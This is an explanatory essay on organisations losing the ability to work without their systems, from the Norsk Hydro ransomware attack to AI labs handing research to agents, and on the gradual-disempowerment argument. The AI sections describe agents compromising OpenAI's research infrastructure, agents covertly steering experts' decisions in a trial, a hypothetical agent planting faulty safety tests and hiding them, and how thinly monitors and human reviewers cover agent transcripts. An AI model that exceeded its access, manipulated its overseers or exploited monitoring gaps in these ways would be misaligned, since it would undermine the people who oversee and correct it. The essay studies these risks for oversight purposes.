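A worker at an operations centre in Hungary was the first person to understand what was happening at Norsk Hydro, about two hours after the encryption began. The worker followed a scripted security procedure and took the entire company offline, including its website, email and payroll. Few employees would dare to do that on their own judgement. A written procedure lets the person on duty act without first having to reach a director in the middle of the night and justify the shutdown.

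To take back control, the operators in Ukraine also had to give up the system they normally used to restore power, shutting it down before they could restore power another way. CISA later advised companies to rehearse plans for running or shutting down safely, on the assumption that the control system may be counteracting their efforts.

Norsk Hydro also had or found spare staff. Salespeople whose computers no longer worked could carry paper, and employees worked overtime and weekends for weeks. Jo De Vliegher, the chief information officer, told BloombergQuint that an attack like this would be lethal to a company whose staff were unwilling to do that. Such goodwill is hard to measure, and it probably runs out, since people who will work weekends for six weeks to save their employer may not do so for a year.

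### Hospitals on paper

There is more direct evidence from hospitals on whether staff follow backup procedures. Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, searched 80,381 reports of patient safety incidents and found 76 that explicitly described a problem during an electronic records outage. Almost half concerned laboratory tests, and many involved confusion over a patient's identity or failure to pass on clinical information. In 46 per cent of the 76 cases, the hospital had no procedure for the outage or staff did not follow it. Staff carried out the procedure successfully in only 28 per cent.

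People file such reports when something goes wrong, so these figures do not measure how often outages harm people. A written procedure is not enough, since some staff had one and did not use it, and others used it and still had an incident.

*Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) uses insurance claims to study how ransomware attacks on American hospitals affected patients. In the first week of an attack, the number of patients treated fell by 17 to 25 per cent, and it took about three weeks to recover. Patients already in hospital when the attack began were more likely to die there. The claims do not show why. Lost skill could explain the deaths, but so could lost information, since even a nurse who is competent with paper charts can't see an allergy that a colleague typed into the computer yesterday.

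### Failures that nobody could miss

The failures in Ukraine and at Norsk Hydro were obvious, because the lights went out in Ukraine and a ransom note appeared on Norsk Hydro's screens. The accountants in Finland had no such warning and produced wrong accounts for months. An AI agent that gradually orders the wrong stock or approves the wrong loans would be more like the accounting software, and manual switches and retired workers willing to help would be of no use until someone noticed the problem.

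The disabled systems also did little that required judgement. Norsk Hydro's software looked up which die an order needed, and staff could get much of that information by phoning the customer. A technician who has closed a breaker can see that the power is back on. Someone who takes over insurance claims from an AI model has to decide each one with no similar sign that the decision is right, and may have nobody to call for the answer.

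Both organisations were also waiting for their computers to come back. Molland compared the experience to throwing every computer and mobile phone out of the window and carrying on for six to eight weeks. That period is long enough to exhaust people but too short to require new training, new recruits or a different way of running the business. An organisation that had to give up an AI system permanently would need all of these, as HMRC did when it left Aspire.

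A firm that decides to stop using an AI tool should find the change easier than Norsk Hydro did, provided that somebody still knows the old method. The firm can choose the date, export its data first and run the old and new methods side by side. Norsk Hydro had to find out what had happened, rebuild its network and keep its furnaces safe while the attackers still had access to its systems.

### Practising without the system

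Norsk Hydro had rehearsed for a cyberattack before 2019 and had emergency plans for the whole company, its divisions and individual plants. Molland believes this helped the company mobilise quickly, but admits that nobody had imagined an attack on this scale. The drills had evidently not revealed that some plants lacked printed orders or that nobody could run certain machines by hand. To find such gaps, a plant has to switch off its software and try to make something, because managers are unlikely to discover them by discussing what they would do.

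American electricity companies are developing plans to run the grid without its digital layer. In Kauffman's *The 'MacGyver Project'*, Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents the larger utilities, says these plans include keeping manual equipment, such as pistol-grip handles, that a company might otherwise remove as obsolete.

Whether a full drill is worth the money depends on how likely an outage is. If a drill costs C a year and the yearly chance of a serious outage is p, the drill pays for itself when it reduces the expected damage from an outage by more than C / p. Suppose a company like Norsk Hydro would lose 5 million kroner of production by switching everything off for a day, and the chance of an attack like the one it suffered is 2 per cent a year. The drill would have to save 5 million / 0.02, or 250 million kroner per attack, which is nearly a third of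 what the real attack cost. It might save that much, but that's far from certain. Printing the orders every Monday, if it costs 10,000 kroner a year, would have to save only 500,000 kroner per attack.

For the same reason, small drills make sense for an office that relies on AI. A claims department could switch off one team's AI tools for a day without warning and record how many claims the team finished, how many of its decisions a second reviewer would change, and what information it could not find. The last is the easiest to forget, but it can reveal problems the team can fix that week, such as not knowing where the AI agent stored its notes on each customer.

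## AI research delegated to AI at Anthropic and OpenAI

Over the past two years, Anthropic and OpenAI have handed a large part of their research to AI agents. Neither company has had an interruption like the one at Norsk Hydro, which learned how much its plants depended on software when attackers disabled it. Most of what outsiders know about the delegation comes from figures the companies choose to publish, which cover far more about how much they have delegated than about what their staff can still do without AI.

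Apollo Research calls this process "handoff", a term its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) used for people giving AI systems significant decision-making power. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), which Apollo published in November, extends the term to all the work of AI research and development. It divides this into doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do. It defines handoff as complete when agents develop their own successors and no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any of that work. Pistillo and colleagues wrote the report to persuade American policymakers to require more disclosure, and its summary sometimes claims more than its evidence supports.

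The companies delegate because agents speed up research. In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, OpenAI says that automated researchers could also help make AI systems safer and build defences against dangerous ones.

Mistakes in this work can carry over from one AI system to the next. Agents already generate training data and help to build and analyse the tests that companies run on new models. If an agent writes a faulty safety test and the next model passes it, the company could then use that model for research, including the next round of tests. Pistillo and colleagues worry most about an agent that does this deliberately because it has goals its developers did not intend. An ordinary bug could start the same chain, but an agent acting deliberately might also try to hide the fault.

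### Doing the work

Pistillo and colleagues report, citing Anthropic's announcement, that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. The share of code is a crude measure of research, because it gives a thousand lines of routine code more weight than ten lines that contain a new idea.

Anthropic also rates its research and development work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). More than 90 per cent of the work is at level 3 or above. At level 3, agents do large pieces of the work under close direction from people, who make the decisions and fit the pieces together.

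Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked, by the company's own measurements. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. By November, the ratio was 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's second post on the subject, *Research acceleration* (2026).

This ratio limits how closely people can supervise the agents. A researcher who spent the whole day watching agents would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent time in August (60 ÷ 3.1) and less than 11 minutes in November (60 ÷ 5.7). The real figures must be lower, because researchers have other work to do. The ratio does not measure how much research the agents did, since an agent can run all day and produce nothing useful.

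*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). In the six months before OpenAI's September post, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Those researchers could evidently still notice and correct an agent's mistakes at least some of the time, though nobody can count the times they should have intervened and didn't.

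OpenAI's researchers also ask each other for help less often. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had failed, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them to work on other improvements. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell. OpenAI takes this as a sign that agents are good at solving such problems, which is probably right. But the specialists may also hear about fewer faults, and newcomers may learn less from watching them work. This is at most an early stage of losing knowledge, because the specialists still work there and could quickly restart the sessions.

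### Fifty transcripts a week

Most of the checking for dangerous behaviour now falls to other AI systems. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did in a session) each week, or roughly one or two in every thousand. The total must therefore be between

100,000 / 0.002 = 50 million and 100,000 / 0.001 = 100 million

transcripts a week. People on the safety review read about 50 of them, after AI has filtered and summarised the flagged ones. They read one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts and one in every one to two million overall. At OpenAI, figures from March imply that the monitors passed between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 internal coding sessions to people.

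These numbers are startling, but they leave out most human supervision. The person who asked an agent to fix a program normally looks at what it did, and none of that counts towards the 50. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists reviews of code changes among the safeguards that can block an agent's work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the constraint on the company's output, so people must still have been doing a lot of it earlier in the year.

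AI also screens the agents' actions before they happen. Anthropic's systems made more than a billion of these decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 actions, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Like the transcript figures, these numbers cover only Anthropic's main internal platform.

Whether 50 transcripts are enough depends mainly on how well the monitors choose them. If they choose well, people may be reading the 50 most worrying cases of the week. But people will not see a dangerous session that the monitors miss, even if they read 5,000 flagged transcripts. Reading transcripts at random would hardly help with rare problems, because someone who read 50 and found nothing wrong could conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only that fewer than about 6 per cent of all transcripts were bad.

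A monitor that resembles the agent it watches may make the same mistakes, in which case it adds little, just like a human checker who errs on the same cases as the agent. Apollo has tested automated monitors at both companies by planting failures in records of real agent work. Nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

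How much people need to read also depends on the kind of result. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about equations for fluid flow. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that reading the text the agents produced would take one person 3,500 to 4,500 years, full time. Nobody has to read it, because a computer checked the proof. A judgement about whether a new model is safe to release has no such check, so people lose more when they cannot follow how agents reached it.

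Pistillo and colleagues also argue that an emergency could overwhelm the reviewers. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers could handle only 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. But reviewers read 50 in an ordinary week, and a company in serious trouble would presumably assign more people. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, so the delay was not caused by a shortage of reviewers.

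### What it means for AI to lead

Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to figures for August the company published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Pistillo and colleagues write in their summary that important decisions, such as safety assessments and whether to deploy a model, are therefore increasingly passing to agents.

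On Epoch AI's scale, AI leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. An agent could therefore count towards the 26 per cent by leading the work of speeding up a program, yet have no say over which model the company releases. Anthropic also says that Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured. OpenAI similarly says that people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write.

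Apollo is more careful in the body of its report than in the summary. It describes decision-making as the least advanced of the three parts and accepts that people still make the most important decisions. Its best evidence of change is a recent Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people contributed little beyond setting the direction. The choice of experiments determines much of what a project finds out, so influence did pass from researchers to agents, even if a person still chose the question.

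An average may also not show where delegation is happening. If Claude leads 26 per cent of all work, it might lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, with people still doing a lot of each project themselves. Or it might lead every task in a quarter of the projects and none in the rest. The published figure would be the same, but people would know much less about the work in the second case.

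### Approving what the agent prefers

People can keep the right to decide and still end up following the agent. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole called the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over the decision real authority. A manager who chooses between three experiments knowing only what an agent has written about them has formal authority but little real authority.

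In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that Anthropic published in 2026, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin tested how AI agents affect experts' judgement calls about research. They covertly assigned agents to favour a particular option. Pistillo and colleagues report that people chose that option 86 per cent of the time.

How alarming this is depends on what people would have chosen without the agents. If people would have split evenly between two options, the agents changed the choices of 36 people in every 100, or nearly three-quarters of the 50 who would have picked the other option. The effect would be smaller if most people already preferred the favoured option. It would be automation bias only if the available evidence showed that the favoured option was worse, and sensible people can disagree about many research decisions.

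The agents in the trial also had a hidden assignment, which most agents at work presumably do not. But an honest agent can favour a bad option by mistake, and the person approving it would find the error just as hard to spot. The trial is therefore good evidence that human approval can be a weak safeguard. It does not measure how often the staff of AI companies approve decisions they would have rejected on their own. Measuring that would require planting flawed proposals in their real work.

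### Why review becomes the slowest step

The companies have a growing incentive to cut the work that people still do. Suppose a research job takes 100 hours, including 20 that people spend reviewing and deciding. Cutting those 20 hours in half saves 10 per cent of the total, which may not seem worth the risk. Now suppose AI does the other 80 hours ten times as fast. The job then takes 28 hours, and reviewing and deciding make up 71 per cent of it. Cutting them in half now saves 36 per cent.

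| How the company does the job | Hours of reviewing and deciding | Hours of other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| AI does the other work 10 times as fast | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| AI does the other work 100 times as fast | 20 | 0.8 | 20.8 |
| AI is 10 times as fast and people review half as much | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| AI is 10 times as fast and people review nothing | 0 | 8 | 8 |

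If reviewing and deciding take up a share h of the original job, and AI does the rest s times as fast, halving the human part saves

(h/2) / (h + (1 − h)/s)

of the time that remains. With h = 0.2, this is 10 per cent when s is 1 and 36 per cent when s is 10, and it approaches 50 per cent as the AI gets faster. The incentive to cut review therefore grows even if review is exactly as useful as before. In the example, halving the review time also saves more than making the AI another ten times faster. Engineers know the underlying rule as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied it to computers in 1967.

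The Next Web reports that, according to Anthropic, once Claude was generating more code, reviewing it became the slowest step. The company also found that its Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person to respond, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

A researcher with ten agents can check one result while the other nine work, so an idle agent is not necessarily a problem. But when agents wait for people, staff time limits how much the company can do, which adds to the pressure to shorten reviews. Each job in the example takes 20 hours of staff time, so people who spent half as long on each could finish twice as many.

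The calculation leaves out the mistakes that review prevents. If 20 hours of checking catches a mistake that would have wasted 200, it saves 180 hours. A manager can see the hours saved each week by skipping review, but may not find out about a missed mistake for months, if ever. The Ukrainian electricity companies would have had a similar reason to cut their repair crews.

OpenAI names computing power as another limit on progress, besides people, and thinks it may become more important. If an experiment has to wait a week for chips, a company gains little by reviewing it two hours sooner. Amdahl's law explains why a company would want to reduce delays from human review, but it could do so without handing review to AI. It could hire more reviewers, or have people check fewer routine changes and spend longer on decisions that are hard to reverse.

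Competition makes the slower options harder to choose, apparently even for the people directing this research. Anthropic has written that an early lead could keep growing once models help build their successors. It has also called for a way to slow or pause development that several companies and countries could verify, because it thinks one company stopping alone would only change who leads. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose mandatory safety rules.

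### How much speed Anthropic would lose

An outside estimate helps to show how much giving up the agents would slow research. METR, an independent AI evaluator, studied Anthropic from August to October 2026, using internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

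METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speedup, again with a lot of uncertainty. It ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as an explanation. Most of the gain came from AI helping researchers, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

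If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress, giving up AI would leave the company at about 1.2 times its earlier pace. Progress would be about 40 per cent slower than with AI, but still slightly faster than in 2024 and 2025. A company in that position depends on AI but could still work without it. This rough calculation assumes that staff could again work as well as they did before they had the agents, which METR's estimate does not measure.

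Even this assessment had to rely partly on evidence that the public cannot check. Pistillo and colleagues note that most of the decisive evidence does not appear in the published version. METR had also planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic gives to safety work, but that check was dropped midway through the study. Anthropic estimates that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. It considers this figure conservative because it classed work that contributed equally to safety and capability as capability work. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations the kind of internal access that its own risk assessors have.

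### Whether the staff could still take over

Anthropic's employees have worried about losing skills. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and carried out 53 interviews (Anthropic, 2025). Respondents used Claude in about 60 per cent of their daily work, up from 28 per cent a year earlier, and estimated that it made them 50 per cent more productive, according to a summary, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. The summary also describes a paradox: people need deep technical skills to supervise AI, but relying on it too much may erode those skills.

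The survey recorded engineers' opinions, and nobody tested what they could do without Claude. Some may have lost more skill than they realised, like the pilots who overrated their hand flying, while others may have worried needlessly. The survey is also dated, because most of the growth in delegation came after it.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it warned more specifically that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand", or rely on AI for tasks that affect whether its tests of models can be trusted. The company did not say how often either happens. Programmers have always accepted some code they do not fully understand, including almost everything they download, but a person had usually written it and could explain it.

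Experienced researchers are unlikely to have forgotten how to program. The median researcher at OpenAI still used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, so most of the staff had been doing their own programming less than a year before. They also still practise parts of it whenever they correct an agent.

Anthropic and OpenAI could lose track of their own systems more easily than they could lose programming skill. If AI writes 90% of the new code, an excellent programmer may open a file and find that no colleague has ever read it closely. The programmer could work out what it does, but doing this for all of a large company's files would take a long time. The company would then lack information rather than skill, like some of Norsk Hydro's plants. To detect the problem, it would have to test programmers on its current code with the AI agents switched off, because a test of general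 programming ability would miss it.

New recruits may never have done the work without AI, and the trial by Shen and Tamkin suggests that they are most likely to lack debugging skills. No AI company has published figures on how well its recent recruits work without it.

The published figures show that people now review much less of each unit of work, but they don't show that staff could no longer take over. At OpenAI, the time available to supervise an hour of agent work fell by almost half in about three months. At Anthropic, the safety reviewers see a tiny fraction of what the company's agents do.

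OpenAI's managers still have the authority to stop some of the work, and they have used it despite the competition. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it needed for training. It then paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls.

In August, OpenAI placed further restrictions on its Astra models, and the computing power used for experiments with them fell by 59 per cent over the following week. Researchers moved computing power to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop. The July pause applied to training and did not test working without coding agents, so it provides little evidence of how the researchers would have managed without them.

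### Plans for an automated researcher

OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says it has already reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Pistillo and colleagues cite this plan as evidence that AI companies expect to complete handoff between 2027 and 2028. But OpenAI describes a researcher that works "under human supervision", and Apollo defines handoff as complete only when nobody supervises. OpenAI also writes that it does not yet know how to safely reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, and that it may not want to get there quickly. Apollo's other source for the dates is a newsletter by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, rather than a company plan. Anthropic writes in *When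 AI builds itself* that full self-improvement is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

In practice, supervising an automated researcher could become little different from handing the research over completely. If the system proposes the experiments, runs them and writes up the results, its supervisors may have little except its own account by which to judge the work, like the people in the 86 per cent trial. Their approval would be a meaningful check only if they had some independent knowledge of the work and enough time to use it.

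Anthropic is considering a requirement for "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research. By November 2026 it had not said which decisions. Obvious candidates include starting a very expensive training run, deploying a new model inside the company, and weakening the monitoring of agents. The company could most easily draw up a list while people still make all these decisions and know what information they need before approving them.

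## The argument that a whole society could lose control gradually

If Anthropic or OpenAI could no longer check its own research, people outside the company could still act. Governments could regulate it, customers could leave, and courts could hear complaints. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could weaken these outside checks too, until humanity had little influence over its own economy, culture and governments. No AI system would have to seize power, or even disobey its users. The argument rests on five premises:

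1. Institutions such as markets and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes, consent and attention.
2. AI could supply most of what institutions now need from people.
3. Competition rewards firms and states that replace people, and pushes aside those that refuse.
4. When people lose influence over the economy, culture or the state, they find it harder to keep their influence over the other two.
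5. Past some point, people would have too little influence left to reverse the change.

The conclusion is that many small replacements, each chosen by somebody, could leave humanity permanently without control of its future and perhaps unable to survive. This claim is much harder to test than one about pilots or accountants, because it concerns a whole civilisation and a kind of AI that does not fully exist yet.

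### Why institutions need people

People influence institutions openly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible influence may matter more. Institutions can't work without people's participation, so they have a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

People in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and they can pay for it because employers need their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US economic output, and workers have received about 60 per cent of that output for over a century. If AI did most of the work, money would no longer go mainly to workers unless governments redistributed far more of it, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

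Earlier machines also replaced workers, but each took over a narrow task and left the more complex ones to people. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over both kinds of task.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gave even some autocracies a reason to educate their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues think it helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to the population they come from. Automated security forces would remove that limit.

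The closest existing comparison is the rentier state, whose government gets most of its revenue from sources such as oil. It can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without asking much of ordinary citizens. Suppose taxes on work provide 60 per cent of a government's revenue. If everyone stopped working for a month, the government would lose 5 per cent of a year's revenue (60 ÷ 12), apart from the damage to the rest of the economy. If those taxes provided only 6 per cent, it would lose 0.5 per cent.

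Culture has also depended on people. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them, which limits how much harm it can do. AI systems that write, recommend and read most material could keep such a belief going without those communities. Kulveit and colleagues give an early, mostly harmless example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, where they became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model.

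### How the losses could add up

People might become richer while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first, because work still requires both people and AI, and then collapse before AI can do every task. Workers could therefore earn record wages shortly before employers stop needing them.

They call this milder outcome relative disempowerment and compare it with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, but their cultures have little influence over the countries they live in.

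In the more extreme outcome, people would struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, so food and housing might become unaffordable even while entertainment became almost free.

Damage can spread between the economy, government and public opinion, even though governments might restrain the economy and public opinion might restrain governments. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking, and companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same with laws and attitudes to AI.

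A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Everyone can then afford food, but people rely on the government for their income, and it no longer needs their taxes. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains more power over what they read.

### Earlier versions of the idea

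Kulveit and colleagues trace the idea to a 2002 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified the ways humanity could lose its future. One of them was a "whimper", in which evolutionary development slowly erodes humanity's potential or its core values. Bostrom treated a slow loss as seriously as a sudden one and pointed out that early choices could commit humanity to such a path long before it reached the end.

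In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which may differ from what they want. For example, an AI system that a city rewards for reducing reported burglaries could prevent burglaries, or it could make them harder to report. If society ran on thousands of such measures, the official figures could keep improving while life got worse. Christiano also warned that training could produce systems that try to expand their own influence, and that these could eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

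Kulveit and colleagues argue that a society could gradually lose control even if companies measured exactly what they cared about and their AI did exactly what they asked. The workers they replaced would still lose their bargaining power.

### Why two sensible firms might both drop their staff

Suppose two firms sell the same service. Both run it with AI but keep some staff who could do the work by hand. Each firm earns £10 million a year after paying £2 million for these staff (the numbers are invented).

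A firm that dismisses its staff can use the £2 million to cut prices, which wins it £3 million of profit from a rival that keeps its staff. But the firm then has no one to cover outages, which cost it an average of £1 million a year if it can borrow the rival's trained staff in an emergency, and £2 million if the rival has none either.

| | Firm B keeps its staff | Firm B drops its staff |
|---|---|---|
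| **Firm A keeps its staff** | A earns £10m, B earns £10m | A earns £7m, B earns £12m |
| **Firm A drops its staff** | A earns £12m, B earns £7m | A earns £8m, B earns £8m |

If Firm B keeps its staff, Firm A earns £12 million by dropping its own and £10 million by keeping them. If Firm B drops its staff, Firm A earns £8 million by doing the same and £7 million by keeping its own. Firm B faces the same choice, so both drop their staff and earn £8 million each, when they could have earned £10 million each by keeping them. Customers save £4 million through lower prices, so everyone is worse off only if the outages cost customers more than that.

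Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, though whether a real market fits that description depends on the numbers. Suppose that during an outage customers switch to a firm that can still serve them, and that this moves £g million a year from a firm without trained staff to a rival that has them. If g is between 1 and 2, it is best for one firm to keep its staff and the other to drop them. If g is more than 2, it is best for both to keep them. A regulator could also solve the problem by charging any firm without a fallback more than £2 million a year.

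Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to keep pushing firms towards less human oversight, because AI will eventually make many decisions faster and better. AI companies already face similar pressure when human review becomes their slowest step. Kulveit and colleagues also quote Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who suggest that automated companies may prefer to deal with other automated companies, which respond faster. A firm that kept people in charge could then lose business partners as well as customers.

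Two firms might agree to keep a minimum number of trained staff, or a government could require it. Agreement between countries is harder. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to preserve their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence.

### If every AI system did what its user wanted

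In response to the paper, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that this could happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user wants. He argued that people could then ask an AI adviser what was likely to happen and have it negotiate for them. Kulveit and colleagues also propose such AI delegates, but they do not think making individual systems obedient would be enough.

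For example, an honest adviser to each of the two firms would tell its manager to drop the trained staff, because that is more profitable whatever the other firm does. The advisers would help more if they could negotiate an agreement between the firms and check that both kept it. Kulveit and colleagues want more investment in such tools for bargaining and forecasting. Greenblatt's objection is therefore strong if AI makes agreements much easier to reach and enforce, and weaker if it mainly makes each side better at pursuing its own interests.

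### Property and votes

Even if nobody needed their work, people might still own the companies and elect the governments. They would then keep the decision rights that Sienicki and Sienicki think people can hold while delegating heavily to AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that share ownership or a basic income could keep people wealthy for some time.

But they doubt that wealth would preserve power. They cite Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position. They also cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who consider whether people could become too weak to protect their property rights. The landowners' example is much better evidence that wealthy people could lose influence than that they could be ruined, since an aristocrat could lose power to factory owners and still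 live very comfortably. The landowners also lost power to other people, who had their own reasons to maintain property law.

Votes could similarly remain valid but matter less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and what existing laws mean. They would keep formal authority over the result but little real authority. How far this goes depends on whether politicians have other sources of advice, and whether voters can still replace them with people who would govern differently.

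### Whether institutions serve people now

The argument seems to assume that today's institutions serve people well, which many people would dispute. Kulveit and colleagues cite one of them, Leggett, who argued in 2021 that corporate capitalism already works against human flourishing. If that is right, people might have less to lose from AI than the argument implies.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that their claim is more modest. They think institutions broadly give people what they want, though not always or fairly, and they acknowledge that institutions have supported discrimination and genocide. They fear losing a limit on how bad things can get, which exists because a system that relies on people eventually collapses if it fails to meet their basic needs.

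That limit has sometimes been very weak. Slave economies relied on enslaved people's work and treated them terribly for centuries, so being needed does not guarantee decent treatment. Governments also don't necessarily turn against people they don't need. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, and many countries support people who will never be able to work. Defenders of the argument could reply that those people have relatives and fellow citizens whose work and votes still count. But Norway's example suggests that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, at least for decades. Nobody knows whether they would last if almost everyone's work became unnecessary.

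### Whether people would notice and react

Kulveit and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They answer that people may see what is happening and still fail to stop it, because the companies that gain from replacing workers can spend some of their profits on influencing laws and public opinion. Any effective restriction also means losing some of the value of AI, so firms have a reason to evade it. They cite Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, who argues that economic and military competition can determine the overall outcome even if each participant can ignore that competition for a while.

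People may also be late to notice that they are losing ability. Yao (2026) argues in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that the first signs of this loss look like progress. Schools receive better-written essays, hospitals get more complete discharge summaries, and public agencies decide cases faster. The loss becomes apparent when a student cannot defend the essay or a caseworker cannot explain the decision. Each successful delegation also removes an occasion when someone would have learned to question the system.

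This reply has limits, because people may still react after a delay. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene, and propose regulation, taxes on AI revenue and better democratic procedures. But they describe limits on AI's influence as stopgaps, and write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

### If other AI systems checked the work

Many lost skills might not matter if one AI system could reliably check another. Chin and colleagues hold a broader version of this view, and they use the example of matches to show how losing a skill can leave people better off. Anthropic and OpenAI already rely on AI to monitor their agents.

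Yao accepts much of this argument. Yao imagines AI that carries out every task flawlessly once someone has set the goal, and argues that people would still need to learn to set and revise goals, give reasons for decisions and challenge them, refuse or redesign an arrangement, and take part in the practices through which people develop judgement. Yao calls the loss of these abilities "capacity dissolution".

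Suppose a public agency uses AI to decide applications for housing support, and a second AI system confirms that every decision follows the rules. One applicant thinks the rules are unfair to people with irregular incomes. A third AI system that finds no errors would not help this applicant, who needs someone who can explain why the agency chose those rules and someone with the authority to change them.

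This is a good reason to keep people capable of questioning an institution's aims, but a weaker reason to preserve their skill at every task. A doctor can let a computer calculate a risk score and still recognise when the result makes no medical sense. Yao's argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, so it does not show how much practice people need to keep that judgement, or that heavy delegation usually destroys it.

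### Dependence, temporary loss and permanent loss

Even if all the objections failed, Kulveit and colleagues would still have to show that the loss was permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki, in their October 2026 analysis of how AI could cause a civilisation to fail, say that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both meaningful influence over the direction of their civilisation and every realistic means of getting it back. They do not count dependence, temporary delegation or an interruption of control as permanent disempowerment.

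| Condition | What someone would have to show | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Doing without the system is costly, but people can still change or replace it | The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude |
| Temporary loss | People cannot control the work for now, but have a way to recover | The Finnish accountants took about two years to relearn theirs |
| Permanent loss | People have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it | None |

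Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities to keep these conditions apart. H(t) is people's effective influence at time t, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. Q is the probability that people avoid a permanent loss, given that some hazardous process is under way:

Q = P(no permanent loss of influence | hazardous process)

A patient under general anaesthetic, for example, has no influence over the operation (H = 0) but will almost certainly wake up and make decisions again (Q close to 1). A society could be in the opposite position if it still made all its important decisions but was closing the colleges, dismissing the staff and repealing the rules it would need to keep making them. H would still be high, but Q would be falling. There is no agreed way to measure H or Q, so they only help to clarify the question.

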